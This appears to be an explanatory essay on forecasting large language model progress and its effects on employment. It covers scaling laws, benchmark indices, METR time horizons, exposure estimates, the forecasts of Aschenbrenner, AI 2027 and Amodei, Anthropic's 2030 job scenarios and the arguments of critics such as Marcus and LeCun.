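# Forecasting the pace of large language model progress and its effects on work

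## What is being forecast, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then, several other companies have built models of similar strength. Each generation could do things the previous one could not, and many people concluded from this that work would change suddenly and broadly within a few years. Did the pace of the gains, and the number of companies able to produce them, justify that expectation?

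The expectation has three steps: models improve fast, many companies have them, and work therefore changes quickly. Each step can hold without the next. A single laboratory could improve its models every few months but ration access to them, or charge more than most employers would pay. Many companies could sell excellent models to employers who use them for very little because they cannot check the output or would be liable for its mistakes. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes roughly this point, that a new record for autonomous work by a model will not by itself persuade American companies to hand tasks over. Work could also change a great deal in years when models barely improved, because employers were catching up with what they had already bought.

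Evidence can count against the forecast only if "sudden", "broad" and "a few years" have fixed meanings. Here, a change is sudden if most of it arrives within about two years, too fast for retirement and ordinary turnover to absorb. It is broad if it shows in employment, hours, pay or the content of jobs across many occupations in several industries. A collapse in the hiring of junior programmers alone would be sudden but narrow. A few years means at most five from the date of the forecast. A forecast made when GPT-3 appeared in 2020 has had its full five years, while one made when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 has until March 2028. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but a limit of twenty years would cover almost any forecast, including those of people who expect slow change.

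### What separates one generation from the next

A generation is a developer's numbered or named step to a clearly stronger model, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers choose the names themselves, so a generation does not measure a fixed amount of progress. The oldest way to get a stronger model is to use more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers can also use more text or choose it more carefully. And they can improve the algorithms. A better network design or training method reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations, so a model can get stronger without new hardware.

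Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In this training, software has the model attempt a problem many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Because the method requires a score, it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

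Compute does not account for every gain. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating Anthropic and estimated that its Claude models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the investigators were confident faster growth in training compute had not caused this. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI in research.

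### Scaling laws

The idea that progress might be predictable owes much to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained networks with from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and recorded each one's prediction error. They measured this error as cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in a test text, averaged over the text.

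The loss fell along a smooth curve. With C for training compute and C₀ for a fitted constant, the curve is

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

provided that the developer has enough data and spends the compute on a model of the best size. Multiply the compute by ten and the constant drops out: the loss changes by a factor of 10^−0.05, about 0.89. A hundredfold increase brings it to 0.79 of where it started. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. To put this in terms of probabilities, a model with a loss of 2 gives the right token a typical probability of about 14%, and ten times the compute would raise that to about 17%.

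*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the later literature and finds that nearly all studies report a small exponent, about 0.05, when they fit a curve of this simple form. It also describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the curve as only a local empirical fit, whose slope can differ from one experimental setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

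Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the training text only 1.8 times, but this advice did not last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so by about 3.2 times each. Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups set the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters and usually falls on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, whatever the length. This made training on less text look worse than it needed to, which contributed to their advice to put most of any new compute into size.

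Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts their exponents at around 0.3. That looks much steeper than 0.05, but these exponents apply only to the parts of the loss above the floor, and to size or data taken alone.

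They then tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this required about as much compute as training Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the switch between the two recipes as a compute multiplier, as if the developer had acquired more hardware. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to use. The episode is mixed evidence for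 forecasters because the smooth curve held, but experts had misjudged how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, and correcting that mistake made models better without more training compute.

None of these formulas identifies the tasks that a given loss makes possible. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, including commas and common words, so a model can improve on it without improving much on, say, tax law. Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps. If a task takes twenty steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% it succeeds in 82%. Steady improvement in each step would therefore produce few successes for a long time, and then a rapid rise that looks like a new ability. This example is simplified, because real models can sometimes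 repair an error later on.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers test abilities directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Strong models all score near 100% on old tests. Most benchmarks stay informative for only a few months or years.

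Their remedy is to link the benchmarks through the models they have in common. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose researchers run model A on an easy test and a middling one, and model B on the middling test and a hard one. The middling test allows a direct comparison of A with B, and each model's results on its two tests show how much harder one test is than the other. With enough such overlaps, an old model and a new one can go on the same scale even if nobody gave them the same test. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

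Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Every model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates those models better, but it is of little use for comparing models much further from its difficulty in either direction.

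Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the recorded scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it reports a 90% interval around each estimate. (The 2025 paper used a simpler least-squares fit, on 1,324 scores from 179 models.) The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores.

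Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points was associated with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Model names are a poor guide to capability. On the paper's scale, which uses smaller numbers, o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, even though GPT-4.5 came out later and has a higher number in its name.

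Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot really capture what a model can do. In their data, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch adds that developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone may download and run) do so more aggressively. If so, the index overstates how close these models are to the frontier, the best performance available at a given date.

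### Task length as a measure of ability

An ECI score has no everyday meaning. METR tried to supply one by measuring models in units of human working time. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

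1. Assemble tasks of very different lengths. Theirs numbered 170, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about one second; in a three-second one, the job is to pick out a shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.
2. Time people on them. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
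3. Run each model on each task about eight times and mark every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time, and the fit finds h and β.
5. Read off h. When t equals h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and should succeed at one in five ten-hour tasks.

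A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Confusing the two is the most common mistake, and it comes first in a list of limitations from METR (2026), by one of the paper's main authors. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

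Measured task length also depends on who is timed. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a fresh hire or a freelance contractor. On a few jobs involving METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a regular employee 7 to 24 minutes.

Estimates are less reliable at the top of the range. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed. METR had timed people on only five of the new suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lee reports a central estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus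 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that, among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. This doesn't undo the general upward trend, but it means that a constant doubling time may not reflect a constant rate of improvement.

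In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the choice of tasks because software can grade only work with a clear right answer, and most paid work is messier. METR seems to accept much of this criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) discusses its revised suite of November 2026, which adds much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that the suite also adds some open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

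### Exposure, adoption and displacement

A long time horizon describes what a model can do, but whether work changes depends on what employers and workers do. People arguing about jobs often switch between exposure, adoption and displacement without saying so. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeper's week might consist of ten four-hour tasks.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a model could in principle speed up or do. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks and a model could help with seven of them, from entering invoices to drafting the monthly report, the bookkeeper's exposure is 70%, even if nobody at the firm has ever used a model. Adoption is actual use. The firm might use a model for only three of those tasks, because its accounting software supports those three and the owner wants a person to handle the rest.

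Displacement is work that people once did and models now do. If the model takes over two thirds of the labour on those three tasks, it displaces eight hours a week, or 20% of the job. Those hours count as displaced whether the bookkeeper loses the pay for them or spends them phoning customers who owe money. In a firm with five such bookkeepers, the displaced hours add up to forty a week, or one full-time job. The owner might leave the next vacancy unfilled, or keep all five and take on more clients. Employment statistics would show a lost job only in the first case.

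A stronger model could raise the bookkeeper's exposure from 70% to 90% on the day of its release. Adoption would rise only once the firm had bought the model, connected it to the ledgers and found someone to check the results. For the effect on work to be sudden and broad, many firms in many industries would have to complete these steps within about the same two years.

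## The view that broad effects on work were only a few years away

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early estimate of how many jobs language models could affect, came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It found that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which the models could affect at least 10% of the tasks, and that about 19% had jobs in which they could affect at least half, by its estimates. Figures like these made broad effects plausible. The argument that the effects would also come soon developed over the next three years, mostly in writing and interviews by people who worked, or had worked, at the leading AI companies.

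### Exposure estimates in 2023

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, used O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters sorted the tasks into three groups. A task was directly exposed if a model used through a chat window could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. "No loss of quality" meant that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task went into a middle group if halving the time would also require extra software built around the model. All other tasks were unexposed.

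The 80% and 19% figures give tasks in the middle group half weight. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four are exposed only with extra software and four are unexposed, its exposure is 20% counting only the direct tasks, 40% at half weight and 60% at full weight. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the models alone, but up to 49% did if all the software that developers might build counted in full. Much of the exposure in 2023 therefore depended on products that did not yet exist.

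The ratings were rough. The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew the models better than most of the jobs. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it chose the same group as the human raters about two thirds of the time. The average share of an occupation's tasks rated as exposed was similar, at 30% for the human raters and 34% for GPT-4. Barbers, oddly, received a fairly high score. The general pattern is more credible. Exposure tended to rise with pay and was higher in jobs that rely on writing or programming.

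Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about when firms would adopt the models, though they expected adoption to be slow at first because firms would have to invent new procedures and tools. Their paper therefore supports the claim that the effects could be broad, but not that they were a few years away. Their measure also does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

Another well-known estimate from that spring, by Goldman Sachs, was that AI exposed the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Three jobs with a third of their work exposed count as one job in that total. This estimate was also not a forecast that 300 million people would be out of work.

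### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Predicting when exposed work will change requires an argument about the pace of progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, offered one in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript he released on 4 June 2024. Its first part, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". AGI has no agreed definition, but Aschenbrenner made the fairly specific claim that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that this didn't require believing in science fiction, only in "straight lines on a graph".

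The lines show effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Using estimates from Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner put the growth in training compute at about half a power of ten a year, or roughly threefold, and the gain from better algorithms at about another half. Together, these increase effective compute about tenfold a year.

He based his forecast on the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 powers of ten, and he put the algorithmic gains at another 1 to 2. He compared the change in ability over those four years to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on standard exams. By the end of 2027 he expected 2 or perhaps 3 more powers of ten from hardware, because companies were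 already planning far larger data centres, and 1 to 3 from algorithms. He summarised this as another 100,000-fold increase, or 5 powers of ten, which would make the next jump about as big as the last one, but starting from the level of a smart high-school student.

The arithmetic is roughly right. Tenfold growth each year for the four and three quarter years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 gives about a 56,000-fold increase. But the low ends of his two ranges combine to give only a 1,000-fold increase, well short of the yardstick.

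The step from effective compute to ability is harder to defend. Comparing a model to a child of a certain age is subjective, and Aschenbrenner himself called such comparisons flawed. Scaling laws don't help much because they predict only a model's average error. He also conceded that developers were running out of text to train on and that progress would level off without new methods. He expected developers to find some, and mentioned reinforcement learning among other approaches. Developers began to use it for reasoning models later that year, which supports his expectation. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

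Aschenbrenner added a third source of gains, which he called "unhobbling", because a better chatbot would not replace many workers by itself. Unhobbling means removing the obvious limits on what a model can do with the abilities it has, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He expected this to turn chatbots into agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and then into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements".

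The drop-in worker is Aschenbrenner's answer to the objection that firms adopt new technology slowly. To get much out of a chatbot, a firm has to connect it to the firm's software, change procedures and teach staff what to ask. A drop-in worker would join the firm as a new remote employee does, with an account, a manager and a list of tasks. Aschenbrenner thought such agents might arrive before firms had finished fitting the weaker models into their work. Much of that effort would then become unnecessary, and the economic effect could come abruptly. This is probably the essay's most important idea for anyone interested in jobs, but it may be too optimistic, because new remote employees also need training, access to confidential files and someone who answers for their mistakes.

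### AI 2027 and self-accelerating research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives more weight than Aschenbrenner did to AI speeding up AI research. A fictional American company trains agents to write code and run experiments, and uses them in its own research. The research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner and is a better researcher than the last. During 2027 the company's systems overtake its human researchers. The company is reluctant to slow down because it fears a Chinese competitor. Jobs are a side issue, and they change because the company also sells cheaper versions of its agents.

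The pace of progress depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI has already doubled the speed of research, and that one more year's worth of research at the original speed would double it again. At the doubled speed, that work takes six months. If each later doubling also needs one year's worth, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and progress soon becomes explosive. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so later doublings may need more research. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the previous one, every doubling takes six months. If it needs three times as much, the intervals get longer. Experiments also need computing time, which adding researchers, human or artificial, does not provide.

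When *AI 2027* came out, there was little direct evidence on this. METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic suggests that the loop has started, but it does not settle whether the next doubling will be easier or harder than the last.

### Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that Axios (2025) published on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He was referring to fields including technology, finance, law and consulting.

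Amodei's forecast is easier to check than a forecast of AGI, since governments measure unemployment every month. But he said "could" and gave no probability, so low unemployment in 2030 would count against the forecast without strictly disproving it. The losses would be broad, but how sudden they were would depend on whether half of entry-level jobs disappeared evenly over five years or within, say, eighteen months.

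In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that displaced workers could not simply move into other jobs, as they have after earlier inventions, because AI is a "general labor substitute", according to Fortune (2026). Workers replaced by a machine that does one task can learn another. But if a model can learn most kinds of desk work, an accounts clerk who retrains as a paralegal may find that the model can already do that job too. In a policy document, Anthropic claims more cautiously that AI may become a general substitute for human labour if its capabilities continue to advance.

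Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had not caused any material rise in US unemployment. His claim fits poorly with Amodei's warnings but does not refute them, because the period they covered had begun only two months earlier.

Other people at Anthropic sounded more certain. Fortune (2025) quoted one Anthropic researcher as saying that a drop in the number of white-collar workers was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined in five". He said existing algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. His colleague Trenton Bricken also expected automation within five years. On this version of the view, jobs would disappear even if research stalled, because companies could collect examples of how people do each kind of office work and train existing types of model on them. The difficulty would then be getting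 the data, since much of what an experienced employee knows has never been written down.

### Anthropic's job scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published a more formal analysis. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy with two groups of workers. In the model, AI can take over some of the tasks of cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales or office jobs and make up 62% of employment. AI does not directly affect the tasks of everyone else, such as electricians and builders.

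The share of work that involves AI is the share of all tasks it can affect multiplied by how often people use it for those tasks. The paper estimates these at 14% and 10% in mid-2026, which implies that AI was involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work. In the extreme scenario, they rise to 50% and 60% over three and a half years. AI would then be involved in 30% of all work, or about half of cognitive work, which is about a twentyfold increase.

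| Assumptions and results for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
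| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first four rows are assumptions and the rest are results. Two further assumptions strongly affect unemployment. One is how easily people move from cognitive jobs to other kinds of work. In the extreme scenario, their search for other work is less than a quarter as effective as in normal times. The other is how fast pay adjusts. In the model, half of the gap between actual cognitive wages and the level that would clear the market closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 2.6%, but cognitive wages would end up 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 24%. The 17.9% figure therefore depends on the assumed speed of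 wage adjustment, which affects how much of the harm comes as lost jobs and how much as lower pay.

Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are "not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some economists who reviewed the work thought it was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected of AI. Typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and about one in ten respondents held views that matched the extreme one.

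The model provides a check on the earlier claims. Goldman Sachs's economists forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues place that forecast near their substantial scenario, in which cognitive unemployment is 4.5%. Unemployment can therefore rise fairly little even when a very large number of jobs are exposed to AI. Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10–20%. However, the model leaves out the recession that might follow if displaced workers spent less, which could push unemployment higher in any scenario.

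The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so stable employment figures in 2026 are compatible with all three. Anthropic's economists told reporters that the next year or two could show which path the economy was on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The late divergence is a fair reason not to dismiss the extreme scenario yet, but it is not evidence for that scenario.

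Press reports often blurred these distinctions. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (2026) opens by saying that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed, but the paper's figure is 17.9%. The paper's 21.5% is the fall in cognitive employment, which is larger because some people who lose cognitive jobs find other work. The headline of NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* puts the loss at one in five jobs by 2030, though the article explains that the figure does not apply to the whole economy. In March, Fortune (2026) had combined exposure with a scenario. It reported both that AI could in theory do 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, far more than people used it for, and that a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" was possible. The 90% is an estimate of what models can do, and the recession is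 a possible outcome under certain conditions, so neither is a forecast in the sense that Amodei's statement was.

### Four premises

The case for expecting broad effects within a few years rests on four premises, though no single author argues for all of them at length.

1. The gains continue at something like their recent rate. Aschenbrenner relies on this most, since his whole method is to extend past trends. Amodei needs it as well, unless his colleague is right that existing algorithms are enough.
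2. Competition makes the models cheap and keeps developers from holding back. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 57 to 85 times less than the original GPT-4 for slightly weaker performance, but he took this mainly as evidence of better algorithms. *AI 2027* relies on rivalry to explain why its fictional company presses on. Korinek and colleagues simply assume how widely people use AI and do not model the companies that sell it.
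3. A capable agent needs little reorganisation around it. This is the point of Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, and the early part of Amodei's window would be hard to defend without it. In the extreme scenario it appears as an assumption, namely that by 2030 people use AI for 60% of the work it can affect.
4. AI speeds up its own development. *AI 2027* depends on this almost entirely. Aschenbrenner needs it less for his 2027 date than for what he expected to follow, and Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require it.

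Broad effects on work within a few years would require continued gains, cheap access and easy adoption over the same period. These conditions are not independent, because a model that improves quickly is also likely to become easier to install and to need less checking. The chance of all three is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances, which would be about 34% if each had a 70% chance. Self-accelerating research is not strictly necessary, though it could keep the gains going if hardware or training data became scarce.

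People who hold this view also have a good reason to expect faster change than in the past. Once a developer has trained a model to do a clerk's job, every customer can use it within days, whereas training a clerk benefits only the office that employs them. Earlier machines had to be manufactured, shipped and installed one at a time, but AI models, though they need data centres, don't need a separate machine for each workplace.

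The view therefore depends mostly on the premise that capable agents can be adopted with little reorganisation of work. Eloundou and colleagues estimated, on their broadest measure, that the models of 2023 could already have halved the time needed for about half of all tasks if they had suitable software. Even rapid gains in capability will not produce sudden effects if building that software and reorganising work around it takes decades, but a few years could be enough if agents can do most of the reorganising themselves.

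## The view that gains from larger models would run down

The case for early effects on work assumes that models keep improving at something like their recent rate. Critics doubted this well before GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, as Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) recounts. The critics' best-supported claim is that developers gain less and less from enlarging pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Even if the critics are right, progress need not stop, because developers can look for gains elsewhere.

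### Each step costs a multiple of the last

The power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted implies diminishing returns. Because the exponent is only 0.05, cutting the prediction error by 10% takes (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2, times the compute. If a developer has spent $100 million on a training run and the price of compute stays the same, a model with 10% less error would cost about $820 million to train. A second 10% cut would raise the cost to about $6.8 billion, and a third cut would raise it to about $56 billion.

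One reply is that each equal cut in error may be worth more than the last, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step task. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker objects that scaling laws reliably predict only the error in pre-training and that its link to useful performance is unclear. Her objection applies equally to optimists who extrapolate the curve and to anyone who infers from it that larger models will disappoint.

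Better algorithms and cheaper chips also reduce the cost of larger models, and so far companies have been able to pay it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and says this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a company can afford an 8.2-fold increase about every eighteen months. But another three years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion, which is hard to believe.

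Developers could therefore run out of funding before they run out of ideas. Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) makes a comparison with NASA, whose share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958 and then halved within five. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected bases on the moon. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, thinks investors are already losing patience. He points out that the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and helps to finance many of the companies that buy them, had fallen 29% in six months. Share prices are a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do, but a developer that can't borrow won't be able to pay for an 8.2-fold increase in compute.

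### Public text is finite

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that a developer who makes a model ten times larger also train it on ten times as much text. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers could exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Yann LeCun puts a typical training set at about 30 trillion tokens.

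On those figures, developers could train on about ten times as much text. If a model also had ten times as many parameters, its training run could use about 100 times the compute, which is roughly the increase OpenAI has historically made with each whole-number GPT generation. By this crude estimate, the text might last for one more such increase. Developers who train small models on extra text to reduce running costs will exhaust the supply sooner, while private archives could extend it.

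*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates a fourfold shortfall in training data for a 2028 model and a fifteenfold shortfall for a 2031 model. Yet it suggests that the 2028 model might still be ahead of the 2026 one by about as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 is ahead of its older Sonnet 4.5.

The main reply is that models can produce their own training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 this way, using reinforcement learning on an earlier model's attempts at hard problems. Carlini also cites research in which language models trained only on weak chess players' games played better than those players. But reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, so it helps least where the only guide is what experts have written. Developers also have to build the practice problems, and Epoch AI has warned that these could become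 a bottleneck too.

### What next-word prediction may leave out

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026 he contrasted them with "systems that understand the real world, which turns out not to be easy", according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). His evidence is that no robot can do the tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive after a few hours of practice. AMI Labs is building "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions.

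LeCun thinks text carries too little of the necessary information. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures. Training text of 20 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, comes to 60 terabytes. Over about 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 115 terabytes, at two megabytes a second. The comparison is weak because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and because people born blind also learn how objects behave.

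It matters more here whether LeCun's objection applies to office work. He accepts that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, and Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he calls them useful but not a route to real intelligence. A model that cannot load a dishwasher might still do most of a bookkeeper's job. LeCun's argument is therefore a better reason to think plumbers' jobs are safe than accountants' jobs, except where desk work depends on judging how a client or a market will react.

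Marcus has a different objection. He argues that neural networks produce plausible answers rather than true ones and need explicit rules to constrain them. In a November 2026 interview, he said that companies had been adding such rules since late 2023 by surrounding their models with ordinary software, while still telling the public that they were only making the models larger. This software, which programmers call a harness, gives the model tools and manages its memory and permissions. The harness for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had more than 500,000 lines of code when Anthropic accidentally published it in March 2026.

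Marcus counts such combinations as "neurosymbolic" AI, the hybrid he has long recommended. He may deserve some credit, since Dario Amodei was still saying in February 2026 that clever new methods mattered much less than compute and data. But the length of the harness doesn't show how much it contributes, because the knowledge of programming is in the model. An employer who wants working code also has no reason to care which part produced it. If harnesses make models more useful, they add another source of gains, which counts against an early slowdown.

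Reinforcement learning also weakens objections to next-word prediction itself, because it rewards a model for reaching a correct answer even by a method that no person has written down. Carlini, who wrote his essay a week before joining Anthropic, admits that he once thought next-word prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He still suspects that some fundamental limit exists, but he asks critics to say in advance what they think it is, because models have already passed so many earlier supposed limits.

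### The running cost of reasoning

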